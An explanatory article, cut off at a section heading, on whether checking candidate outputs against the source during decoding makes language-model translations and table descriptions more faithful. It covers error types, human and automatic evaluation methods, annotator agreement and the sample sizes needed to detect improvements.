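# Checking candidate outputs against the source during decoding: does it make translations and table descriptions more faithful?

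## What a faithful output is and how a language model chooses its words

When a language model translates a sentence or describes a table, that sentence or table is the source. The output is faithful if it conveys the source's content without adding to it, contradicting it or leaving parts out. Unfaithful output is easy to miss. *M²PO* (2025) notes that in translation, fluent wording tends to hide both invented and missing content.

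Some remedies retrain the model, while others change only decoding, the stage at which a program turns the model's word probabilities into text. The program gives each candidate word, phrase or complete output a score, called a check, for how well it fits the source, and keeps the best candidate. The central experiments on checks during decoding date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than those of December 2026, so it matters how often current models still make mistakes, and of what kind.

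### Faithfulness and factuality

Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, illustrate the problem with a table about one patient:

| Age | Sex | Symptoms | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Male | Persistent cough | Pneumonia | Antibiotics |

Here are three descriptions of him, the first adapted from theirs. Each contains one error.

| Description | Error |
|---|---|
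| A 45-year-old man with a persistent cough due to pneumonia is taking amoxicillin. | Addition: the table does not say which antibiotic |
| A 45-year-old man with a persistent cough due to bronchitis is taking antibiotics. | Contradiction: the diagnosis is pneumonia |
| A 45-year-old man with pneumonia is taking antibiotics. | Omission: the cough is missing |

The first description is unfaithful because nobody could learn it from the table, though it may well be true. Doctors often prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, and the patient's own doctor might confirm the description. Faithfulness means agreement with the source, whereas factuality means agreement with the world. A similar error in translation is over-translation, which *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines as adding unwarranted specificity or detail.

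The two standards can conflict. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to put facts into sentences, some of them deliberately false. One input gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year, although its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. This correction misleads a reader who wants to know what a database contains, and it hides the database's error. Such overrides seem to be uncommon, since false inputs lowered the average faithfulness rating across the nine models by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

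Definitions in the literature are often narrower than the one above. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) counts an output as unfaithful if it contains a span that the source does not support. Such spans are either intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, or extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the survey's translation example, the Chinese source means "Michael goes to the bookstore on Thursday", and the faulty output adds that he goes happily and with a friend. Both additions are extrinsic errors. The third description of the patient would count as faithful under this definition, since the table supports every word of it. Omissions therefore have to be counted separately. What counts as an omission depends on the task, because a translation has to carry everything over, while a table description may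 only have to cover selected cells.

A text can use only the names and numbers in the table and still be false. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had four models write statements with words such as "all", "most" and "no" about small statistical tables. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, referred to nothing outside the tables, but human annotators found only 56% of its statements true. A check only for names and figures missing from the tables would not have caught the false statements.

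### From probabilities to words

A language model does one thing at each step: given the source and the words written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). Write x for the source and y for an output of n tokens. The probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

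In practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking.

Several decoding methods can turn these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step and never revises earlier choices. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each of them, and retains those with the highest probability so far, so it can keep an output with a less likely first word if a highly likely second word follows. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same source can produce different texts on different runs.

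Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model describing the patient has got as far as "The man is taking". Two openings are in the running:

| First token | Probability | Second token | Probability | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| antibiotics | 0.5 | (full stop) | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| oral | 0.4 | antibiotics | 0.9 | 0.36 |

Greedy decoding picks "antibiotics" and then the full stop, which gives a faithful sentence. Beam search with room for two partial outputs keeps both openings and settles on "oral antibiotics", because that text has a probability of 0.36 and the greedy one has 0.30. The more thorough search finds a more probable text, but it is unfaithful because the table does not mention how the man takes his medicine. Greedy decoding was faithful only by chance, since it would also have chosen "oral" if the 0.5 and 0.4 were swapped. Sampling would write "oral" in 40% of runs.

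A language model may favour a word that the source does not support. Duong and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which the model combines the input with general patterns from its training data. For example, it may produce "oral antibiotics" partly because the phrase is common. A word's probability reflects both how well it suits the source and how often people write such things, and the single number does not separate the two.

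A check gives each candidate a second score alongside its probability. An ideal check would give a candidate 1 if the table supports every word and 0 otherwise. The decoder could multiply this score by a weight and add the result to the natural logarithm of the candidate's probability. The logarithms of 0.36 and 0.30 are about −1.02 and −1.20, so any weight above about 0.18 reverses the order and puts the faithful sentence first. Real checks only estimate support, and they differ considerably in what they measure.

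A check during decoding doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that produce the probabilities. Given the same source and the same opening words, the model will still give "oral" a probability of 0.4. SCOPE, the method that Duong and colleagues propose, instead trains the model further on pairs of good and deliberately corrupted descriptions, which changes the probabilities themselves. Because a check during decoding changes only the choice among candidates, even a perfect check would have no faithful sentence to pick if the decoder offered only "oral antibiotics" and "oral amoxicillin".

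### The test sets and the automatic scores

Translation experiments mostly use two collections. Flores contains the same sentences in many languages, and *XQ-MEval* (2026) chose it because several native speakers had carefully validated the translations. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, releases new texts each year and compares the systems that teams enter. Its 2025 round covered 30 language pairs. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obviously bad outliers.

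There are three standard datasets for table descriptions. E2E has short lists of restaurant attributes, such as name and price range. WebNLG has one to seven facts per item, each in the form subject, relation, object, and the output should express all of them. ToTTo has Wikipedia tables with some cells highlighted, and the model must write one sentence about those cells. WebNLG is particularly useful for studying faithfulness because its 2023 edition came with human annotations of omissions and additions on 100 samples (*XQDT*, 2026).

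Since human judgement is slow and expensive, most experiments also report automatic scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | How many short word sequences the output shares with a human-written reference |
| BERTScore | How close the output is in meaning to the reference, using a language model's numerical representations of the words |
| COMET | A trained model's prediction of how people would rate a translation, from the source, the translation and usually a reference |
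| Entailment score | A classifier's estimate of whether the output follows from the source |
| FactKB | A classifier's estimate of whether the facts in a text agree with its source, after training on facts from knowledge bases |

BLEU and BERTScore don't use the source, so they are poor measures of faithfulness. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tables from ToTTo. Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to five raised its BLEU score from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered its entailment score from 0.78 to 0.52. The outputs became more like the reference sentences but, by this measure, less faithful to the tables. The entailment score is also imperfect, because a fluent sentence with one wrong name can still score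 high. Reference-based scores are poor measures of faithfulness for stronger models too. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, found that on WebNLG these scores correlated strongly with one another (0.62 to 0.92) but only weakly with a language model's judgement of faithfulness to the source (0.06 to 0.36).

Automatic scores can also be biased towards systems that use similar scores to choose their outputs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank candidates.

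### How often current models are unfaithful

On short lists of facts, errors have become infrequent. The best recent count comes from Priyanka and colleagues, who read the outputs of two models for the same 110 WebNLG items. Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large open model prompted with three examples, added unsupported content in 9 outputs and dropped a fact in 1. T5-large, an older and much smaller model that they had trained on the task, was unfaithful in 14 and dropped facts in 11. The difference between 9 and 14 could easily be due to chance. Nemotron never contradicted the data or garbled a name, and its nine unfaithful outputs all added plausible details. T5-large made both kinds of error, and it erred more often on longer inputs. A language model acting as judge flagged 8% of its outputs for inputs of one or two facts and 26% for inputs of four or more.

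An earlier count, in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), gave broadly similar results. Six experts judged outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. Llama 3.3 stated unsupported facts in 5% of cases, made minor slips such as misspelt names in 7%, and omitted something in 6%. For BART, a model from the same generation as T5, the figures were 40%, 22% and 25%. Early work on faithful decoding tried to fix models of roughly this class, so a method that helped then had far more errors to remove than it would have today.

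Larger counts exist, but they rely on language models as judges, and the counts differ between judges. Kochelka and colleagues collected 11,388 outputs from each of their models, using greedy decoding. For the two largest models, with over 100 billion parameters each, the judge Kimi K3 flagged hallucinated content in fewer than 1% of outputs. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged it in 3% to 11% of the same outputs, depending on whether the generating model had classed the input as true, fictional or false. Kimi's overall ratings matched human ones much better, which favours the lower figure. But the two judges that Priyanka and colleagues tested caught only one of the twelve elaborations that human annotators had found in their sample, so a low count may mean that the judge misses this kind of addition. The human figure of about 8% seems safer for now, although the sample is small.

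The rate also depends on what the model has to do with the table. In the experiment with "all" and "most", which required counting and comparing rows, annotators judged 96.5% of GPT-OSS-120B's statements true, compared with the 56% for Llama 3.1 8B. Eida and colleagues used tables of 15 rows.

Translation is harder to summarise because the largest evaluations do not separate unfaithful wording from clumsy wording. According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators at WMT26 marked 561,481 error spans across 48 systems and graded 49.1% of them major, but the published data do not include error types. Human translations made from scratch also contained errors, with 1.22 marked spans per segment, 0.30 of them major. A set of translations selected from the outputs of several models had 1.58 marked spans per segment, 0.55 of them major.

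Even the total number of errors is uncertain. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators check part of the English–Russian material from WMT24 without time pressure. The translators found 4.66 errors per segment, where the original campaign had found 0.65. The results suggest that the leading systems of 2024 may already have passed human translators in accuracy while still trailing them in fluency. If so, a good share of the remaining errors are errors in fluency, which comparing the output with the source would not remove.

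Studies that record error types suggest that plain additions and omissions are a minority of errors. In *LQM* (2026), linguists annotated translations between English and seven Arabic dialects by six language models. Of the errors they found, 7.4% were additions, 5.8% were missing content and 60% were mistranslations, a label the annotators tended to use as a catch-all. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), translations of two Greek texts by the physician Galen contained 435 errors, including 17 additions and 9 omissions. These are shares of errors rather than of sentences, and both settings are unusually difficult, so they are little guide to how often an ordinary German or Chinese translation contains such errors.

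Models also differ from one another more than such averages suggest. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined suspicious passages in translations by three commercial models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. The most common major error was omission or truncation, and Grok 4.3 produced 48 of the 52 cases. GPT-5.5 made nine major errors in total. The kind of text that models add to translations has also changed. Older translation systems sometimes repeated themselves or produced text unrelated to the source. Additions by language models may be only partly detached from the source, which makes them harder to detect, according to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026).

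## How people judge whether an output is faithful

An error count depends on who looks for the errors and what instructions they are given. Popov and colleagues hired translators who found about seven times as many errors as the original WMT24 campaign had. Readers therefore need to know how the judges worked to tell whether a check during decoding helped.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) divides human evaluation into scoring, where judges rate each output on a scale, and comparing, where they compare outputs with one another or with a reference. "Hallucination" is the usual word in this literature for content that the source does not support. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Judges sorted outputs into categories in 28 of them, used a rating scale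 in 14, marked spans of text in 12, and compared outputs in pairs in only 5.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

In the quickest design, a judge sees a source and one output from each system, and picks the most faithful output. The system with the most votes wins.

Voting for the best output doesn't measure how good the winner is. If every description of the pneumonia patient mentions amoxicillin, which is not in the table, that error cannot affect the choice, and the judge will decide on something else, perhaps fluency. If two outputs are equally faithful and the judge cannot declare a tie, they have to guess, which moves the results of a close contest towards an even split.

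The result also depends on which systems are compared. Suppose judges prefer system B to system A on 60 of 100 inputs. If we add system C, whose outputs are nearly the same as B's, B and C may get 30 votes each, and A comes first with 40 even though A's and B's outputs haven't changed. Best–worst scaling, which asks judges to pick the worst output as well as the best, gives more information per judgement. Li and colleagues suggested it in their 2022 survey as a more effective way to assess hallucination.

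With many systems, a judge cannot read all the outputs at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA* that a system is then at a disadvantage if it happens to appear mostly beside strong competitors. They add that organisers have usually corrected for this with a statistical model of each system's ability. The resulting ranking is harder to interpret than a simple average.

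### Comparing two outputs, and what counts as a tie

In a side-by-side comparison, annotators see the source with two outputs and judge which output is more faithful or whether they tie. Duong and colleagues used this design to compare their SCOPE training method with ordinary training on the same task. Five annotators each received 25 tables from ToTTo, with one description from each model. The annotators preferred SCOPE on 40.0% of the tables and the ordinary model on 15.2%, and called the other 44.8% ties.

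Their instructions told annotators to rate a pair as a tie if both descriptions had one or more faithfulness problems. Consider two descriptions of the pneumonia patient, a 45-year-old man:

- A 54-year-old woman with a persistent cough due to pneumonia is taking amoxicillin.
- A 45-year-old man with a persistent cough due to pneumonia is taking amoxicillin.

The upper description has three errors and the lower one has one. Most readers would call the lower one more faithful, but under this rule the pair is a tie. A method that cut the errors in every such output from three to one would remove two thirds of them but win no comparisons.

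The rule can even reverse a result. Here are invented error counts for ten tables, each described once by plain decoding and once by decoding with a check:

| Number of tables | Errors, plain decoding | Errors, with check | Winner if two faulty outputs tie | Winner if fewer errors wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Tie | Check |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Plain | Plain |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Check | Check |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie | Tie |

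Which method wins depends on whether two faulty outputs count as a tie. If they do, plain decoding wins by two tables to one, with seven ties. If the output with fewer errors wins instead, the check wins by seven to two, with one tie. Plain decoding is better for someone who has to throw away any text with an error, because it produced three error-free descriptions and the check only two. But an editor who will correct every error has less to fix with the check, which made 8 errors in total compared with 19 for plain decoding.

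The rule also limits what we can learn from the published percentages. If the annotators followed it strictly, a win for SCOPE means that its description was clean and the ordinary model's was not, but a tie can mean two clean descriptions or two faulty ones. The ordinary model's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 40.0% to 84.8%, and SCOPE's anywhere from 15.2% to 60.0%, with the ordinary model's always 24.8 percentage points higher.

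Even with the rule settled, papers can report ties in several ways. SCOPE's win rate is 40% of all tables, 62% if each side gets half of the ties, and 72% if ties are excluded. All three figures come from the same 125 judgements, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the number of ties.

Omissions are also difficult to judge. The instructions define a text as faithful if the table supports everything in it, so a text that leaves information out can still be faithful. But they also tell annotators that a description should not omit information, so two careful annotators could judge the same omission differently.

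### Counting errors by type

In another design, judges see one output at a time with its source and mark which kinds of error the output contains, or count the errors of each kind. Unlike comparisons, this gives separate rates for additions, contradictions and omissions, so it can show whether a method reduces additions by leaving things out.

The number of errors recorded depends on the list of error types. When the description gives the patient bronchitis where the table has pneumonia, one judge may record a single contradiction, while another may record two errors, an addition (bronchitis) and an omission (pneumonia). If judges only mark whether each type is present, an output with three additions looks the same as an output with one. Judges may not record errors of a type that is not on the form, as often happens with omissions. A plain count also gives a wrong diagnosis the same weight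 as a misspelt name.

In some studies, annotators mark where each error occurs and classify it by type. For *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of annotated language-model outputs, annotators saw the source material and six models' responses on one page. They highlighted every hallucinated span and assigned it to one of four types. Marking the spans makes the error count easier to audit, because a second reader can see which words the annotator objected to.

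### Marking error spans in translations

WMT ranked systems by comparisons from 2008 until 2017, when it changed to direct assessment, in which judges score each translation from 0 to 100. Direct assessment is cheap, but Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, note that its scores vary a lot between judges and reflect fluency more than preserved meaning. A fluent translation with an invented detail can therefore score well.

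The more thorough alternative is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A trained expert sees the source and the translation, highlights each faulty stretch of the translation, and gives it a category, such as terminology or style, and a severity. WMT's usual formula then turns the marks into a score:

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

A translation with four minor errors scores −4, which is better than the −5 for a translation with one major error. Longer texts tend to score worse simply because they have room for more errors. The same mistake can also count twice. In an example from Kocmi and colleagues, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data. The verb form has two separate parts, so the annotator marked both.

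Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper method. The annotator highlights errors and marks each as minor or major, but does not categorize them. The annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible, and each system's rank depends on its average score. In a test on English–German translations from WMT23, annotators took a median of 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. Each method put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as WMT's own MQM campaign.

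Neither method handles omissions well, because a missing phrase has no words in the translation to highlight. ESA annotators mark omissions with a "[missing]" tag, which doesn't show what was left out or how much. ESA also doesn't categorize errors, so an invented detail and a clumsy phrase can get the same mark, and a method that only improved the grammar could raise the score without making translations more faithful.

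The severity of an addition depends on the guidelines too. The 2024 guidelines reserve "major" for errors that change the meaning significantly or make it hard to understand, so an annotator might mark a harmless-looking extra detail as minor. Under the revised guidelines by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators mark all unsupported extra text as major. Changing the same addition from minor to major would multiply its penalty by five under the MQM weights.

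Annotators also overlook errors, even obvious ones. To test this, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences such as "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." MQM annotators marked 76% of these planted errors and ESA annotators only 56%. However, the ESA annotators scored the undamaged version higher in 86% of cases, so they apparently noticed many errors that they didn't highlight. Additions by a language model are usually fluent and plausible, so annotators may well miss them more often than they miss random words.

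#### Showing several translations at once

Zouhar and colleagues adapted ESA so that annotators see up to four translations of the same document side by side, but still mark errors and score each translation separately. They tested it on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and a human translator. The best arrangement, with three translations on screen, cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and brought different annotators' scores closer together.

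Annotators marked fewer errors with three translations on screen than with one (1.5 per segment compared with 1.9), and every system's average score rose. They might have been expected to find more, since an error in one translation can draw attention to the same error in another. Showing three at once is faster and more consistent, but there is no sign that it is more thorough.

The ranking also changed slightly. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at a time. Position on the screen made little difference, and a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by only about 0.5 points on average, so most of the change in ranking is probably noise.

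### How far judges agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer. It is flattering when errors are rare. Two judges who each flagged a random 8% of outputs, without reading any of them, would agree on 85%, mostly because both had left the output unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

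A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two random judges would score about 0.

Judges largely agree when the errors are clear and they know where to look. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), researchers deliberately altered model outputs, and trained native speakers compared each altered version with the original. Their average kappa was 0.83. Judges agree less on errors that models make by themselves. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), which covered translation, paraphrase and writing definitions, annotators were divided on whether an output was a hallucination for 29% to 32% of items.

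Annotators agree less about where an error is than about whether there is one. In *RAGTruth*, the two annotators of each response agreed in 91.8% of cases at the level of the whole response and in 78.8% at the level of spans. Agreement is much lower in translation. When Kocmi and colleagues asked their MQM annotators to repeat the same work two months later, the annotators marked an error overlapping the earlier one in only 29% of cases, and the error also had the same category and severity in 12%.

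Different groups of annotators can have very different thresholds for marking an error. On the same English–German translations, two groups using ESA marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per segment, and two using MQM marked 0.53 and 3.37, a more than sixfold difference. Error rates from different studies therefore can't be safely compared, even if both studies used MQM. Comparisons within a single campaign are much safer because a strict annotator is strict with every system. The close match in system rankings supports this.

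Individual scores are noisy as well. In the English–Japanese study, two annotators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average, depending on how many translations they saw at once. The best system averaged only about 4 points more than the fourth-placed one, and detecting a difference that small requires many judgements.

Better instructions help annotators agree. Zouhar and colleagues gave annotators clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with described steps, but still showed them one translation at a time. The average difference between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, and they marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8.

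### What published evaluations leave out

Readers often cannot tell how well the judges agreed or what they were asked to do. Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues examined, 27 gave no figure for agreement, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and 2 low. Two is suspiciously few, given how often judges disagree in studies that measure agreement carefully. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that some researchers who found poor agreement chose not to report it.

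Guidelines were missing from 18 evaluations, and only 6 included examples for the annotators. Without the guidelines, a reader of a side-by-side comparison cannot know whether two faulty outputs counted as a tie. Only 22 evaluations described any quality control, such as a pilot study or training. Five evaluations gave no definition of hallucination, and some definitions were of little use. Under one, judges were to give a 0 for "no stuff that is not factual", which leaves unclear whether they should check against the source or against the world.

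Reporting was no better at prestigious venues. Of the 17 evaluations from ACL, one of the leading conferences in the field, 9 included guidelines, compared with 7 of the 8 from INLG, a smaller conference on language generation. Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that authors state what judges compare the output with, whether unverifiable content counts as an error, and how finely error types are divided. They also ask reviewers not to reject a paper just because agreement between judges is low, since some disagreement reflects real ambiguity in the outputs. That seems right, because rejecting such papers rewards authors who don't report agreement.

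### Language models as judges

Human judging is slow, and researchers increasingly use language models instead. Schmidtová and colleagues counted one paper on hallucination that used a language model as a judge in 2023, and 40 in 2024. They say these judges should be validated against human judgments for each new dataset or task.

Similar totals are weak evidence that an automatic judge agrees with people. Duong and colleagues had both GPT-4 and human annotators compare SCOPE with ordinary training on ToTTo. GPT-4's judgments gave SCOPE 35% wins, 47% ties and 18% losses, close to the human 40%, 45% and 15%. But two judges can produce the same totals while disagreeing about many individual tables. Each table in the human evaluation had only one annotator, so there is no measure of how well people agreed with one another on this task.

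In an experiment on sentences with words such as "all" and "most", Eida and colleagues had each model write a short Python program to test each of its own statements against the table. The programs' results matched the human labels for 91.2% of the 2,400 statements. Agreement was 97.5% for the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 79.7% for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B.

In 172 of the 211 disagreements, a program had rejected a true statement. Some programs treated "most" as "all", so a single exception made the statement false. Others rejected an "X or Y" statement because only one condition held. Such mistakes distort comparisons between models because the weaker model made more of them. GPT-OSS-120B was 48 percentage points more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B by the programs' count, but 40 points by the human count. Using one strong model to check every model's statements might avoid part of this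 problem, though Eida and colleagues did not test that.

Running code works well for checking claims that depend on counting rows, but less well for catching plausible added details. The model judges that Priyanka and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the added details that people had found. High agreement with people in one setting is therefore little reason to trust a model judge in another, especially where most outputs contain no errors and a judge can agree with people by approving nearly everything.

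A compromise is to combine human and automatic evaluation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), a model suggests error spans within ESA, and a person then edits them and assigns the score. This saves effort, but seeing the suggestions first may make the person less likely to notice errors the model missed.

### How many outputs a comparison needs

Even perfect judges see only a sample of outputs, and another sample would give a different error rate. If 40 of 100 outputs contain an error, the standard error of that rate is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate, so here it runs from about 30% to 50%. Across many repeated studies, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

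Suppose a check lowers the true error rate from 40% to 30%, and a study judges 100 outputs from each system, using different inputs for each. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 10 percentage points plus or minus 13, which includes zero. A study of this size has only about a 32% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, even though the check removes a quarter of the faulty outputs.

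Researchers usually aim for an 80% chance, called 80% power, with a 5% risk of declaring a difference where none exists. The number of outputs needed per system is

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7))² / 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The average of the two error rates is 0.35, and the difference between them is 0.1. Because the difference is squared, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many outputs.

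The study needs more outputs if annotators overlook errors. Suppose each faulty output contains one error and annotators miss 44% of these errors, the share of planted errors that ESA annotators left unmarked. The observed rates would then be about 22% and 17% instead of 40% and 30%, and the study would need about 790 outputs per system.

#### Using the same inputs for both systems

Some tables are hard to describe, and any system will tend to make errors on them. If two systems describe different tables, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. Giving both systems the same tables prevents this. The difference between their error rates then depends only on the tables where one system made an error and the other did not.

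McNemar's test, which Duong and colleagues applied to GPT-4's verdicts, uses only the inputs on which one system succeeds and the other fails. If b and c are the numbers of such inputs won by each system, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Their human evaluation had 50 wins for SCOPE and 19 losses, which gives a statistic of 13.9. The 95% interval for the gap between the two models runs from about 12 to 37 percentage points, so SCOPE's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

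How much pairing saves depends on how often the systems succeed and fail together. Each row below describes a fall in the error rate from 40% to 30%, with 80% power at the 5% level:

| Only the output with the check is clean | Only the plain output is clean | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 18% | 359 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |

The top row assumes that the two systems' errors are unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. In the bottom row, the check seldom spoils a good output, and the study needs less than a third as many inputs. A check that leaves most outputs unchanged is likely to be closer to the bottom row. For translation scores, Kocmi and colleagues similarly recommend a paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) over one that treats the scores as separate samples, because all systems translate the same segments.

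Low error rates make improvements harder to detect. Priyanka and colleagues found an error rate of about 8% for a current model. An unpaired study would need about 550 outputs per system to show that a check had halved that rate. If the check corrected 5% of the outputs and introduced errors into 1%, a paired study would still need about 290 inputs, more than twice the 110 that Priyanka and colleagues read.

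## Choosing what the check measures

A check can compare an output with its source in two directions. A recovery check measures how well someone could reconstruct the source from the output alone, so it penalises omissions. A support check measures whether the source justifies everything in the output, so it penalises additions, but a sentence that skips half the table can still get a perfect score. Both penalise contradictions. For example, a wrong diagnosis lacks support in the source and also leads the reader to reconstruct the wrong value.

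Suppose a table has four fields about a restaurant: its name (The Mill), food (Italian), price range (moderate) and area (riverside). The decoder offers three sentences, and the scores are invented:

| Candidate | Recovery | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill is an Italian restaurant by the river. | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| The Mill is a moderately priced Italian restaurant by the river with friendly staff. | 0.66 | 0.10 |
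| The Mill is a cheap Italian restaurant by the river. | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The recovery score here is the probability that a model assigns to the four values after reading the sentence. Each correctly stated value contributes a factor of 0.9, so the sentence that mentions friendly staff scores 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The sentence without a price still gets a factor of 0.3 for "moderate", because that value is common enough for the model to guess. The word "cheap" lowers that factor to 0.05.

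The recovery check picks the sentence with the invented staff, and the support check picks the one that omits the price. Mentioning friendly staff doesn't lower the recovery score because it doesn't make any of the four values harder to predict. An addition can even help predict a value. In the description of the pneumonia patient, "amoxicillin" points to "antibiotics" almost as well as the word itself. The penalty for an omission also depends on how easy the missing value is to guess. If nearly all restaurants in the training data were moderately priced, leaving out the price would barely lower the score.

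A decoder can combine the checks by multiplying the logarithm of the support score by a weight and adding the logarithm of the recovery score. With these numbers, the sentence that omits the price scores higher if the weight is above about 0.49, and the one that mentions friendly staff scores higher if the weight is lower. Setting the weight therefore means deciding which error is worse. If a description need not cover every field, the decoder can rely mostly on support.

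### Recovering the source

Recovery checks come from an older approach to machine translation, the noisy channel, which treats the source as a garbled version of the translation. It starts from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the probability of the translation as ordinary text, and p(x | y) is the backward likelihood, the probability of the source given the translation. If all the models were perfect, ranking by p(x | y) × p(y) would give the same order as ranking by p(y | x), because p(x) is the same for every candidate. Real models make different mistakes, so combining them can help.

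The ordinary model commonly errs by following the words it has already produced instead of the source. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English system on medical texts and tested it on other material. For a German sentence meaning "But be subtle about it", the system produced a fluent statement about drug levels in patients with renal impairment. A backward model should give the German sentence a very low probability given that output.

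Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, applied the idea to neural systems. They generated a list of complete translations and reranked it with this score:

score(y) = log p(y | x) + λ log p(x | y) + γ log p(y) + η × length

The three weights (λ, γ and η) were chosen to maximise BLEU rather than any measure of faithfulness. *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation* (Yee, Dauphin and Auli, 2019) reported gains of up to 4.0 BLEU over the ordinary model, and noted that top-ranked WMT systems of 2019 used such reranking in four translation directions. The largest gains needed very large beams. *Amortized Noisy Channel Neural Machine Translation* (2021) gives 50 to 100 candidates as the usual number.

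According to Müller and colleagues, reranking complete translations worked at least as well as scoring partial ones during beam search, and took less computation. A likely reason is that an unfinished translation doesn't yet cover all of the source, so a low backward likelihood may reflect either an omission or a word still to come. Methods that score short spans by pointwise mutual information have the same problem.

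Reranking barely improved the translations that most needed it. Müller and colleagues reranked 50 candidates per sentence, which raised BLEU from 61.4 to 62.7 on medical text but only from 11.7 to 11.8 on average in the four unfamiliar domains. They suspected that the candidates were too similar to one another for reranking to help much. They had also tuned the reranking weights on medical text. In a manual evaluation of 100 sentences per domain, 35% of the ordinary system's translations in the unfamiliar domains were fluent but inadequate, compared with 2% for medical text. Training the model to reconstruct the source from its own translations lowered the 35% to 29%. This drop came from training, not reranking, and the sample is small enough that it is suggestive but not conclusive. They did not report the same percentage for reranked translations.

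*Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg, 2019) describes a 2018 system by Agarwal and colleagues that applied the same idea to descriptions of data. The system generated several descriptions by beam search. A second model, trained to turn text back into data, then picked the description that best translated back to the input.

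Backward likelihood can in principle expose additions too, if we measure how it changes when we delete words from the translation. In *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2022) removed phrases from a translation one at a time and flagged a phrase if the source became more likely without it. To find omissions, they removed phrases from the source and tested whether the translation became more likely. For example, if a German translation leaves out "after landing", it becomes more likely when those words are removed from the English source.

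Human annotators had marked an omission in 22% of the English–German segments that the method flagged for omissions, but an addition in only 4% of those it flagged for additions. The figures for Chinese–English were 26% and 2%. Real additions were rare in the data, which lowers the percentage for any detector, and the annotators had overlooked some of the errors that the method found. Still, the restaurant example would lead us to expect this gap, because deleting "with friendly staff" hardly changes the probability of the four fields and so leaves the method little to detect.

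### Testing support with an entailment model

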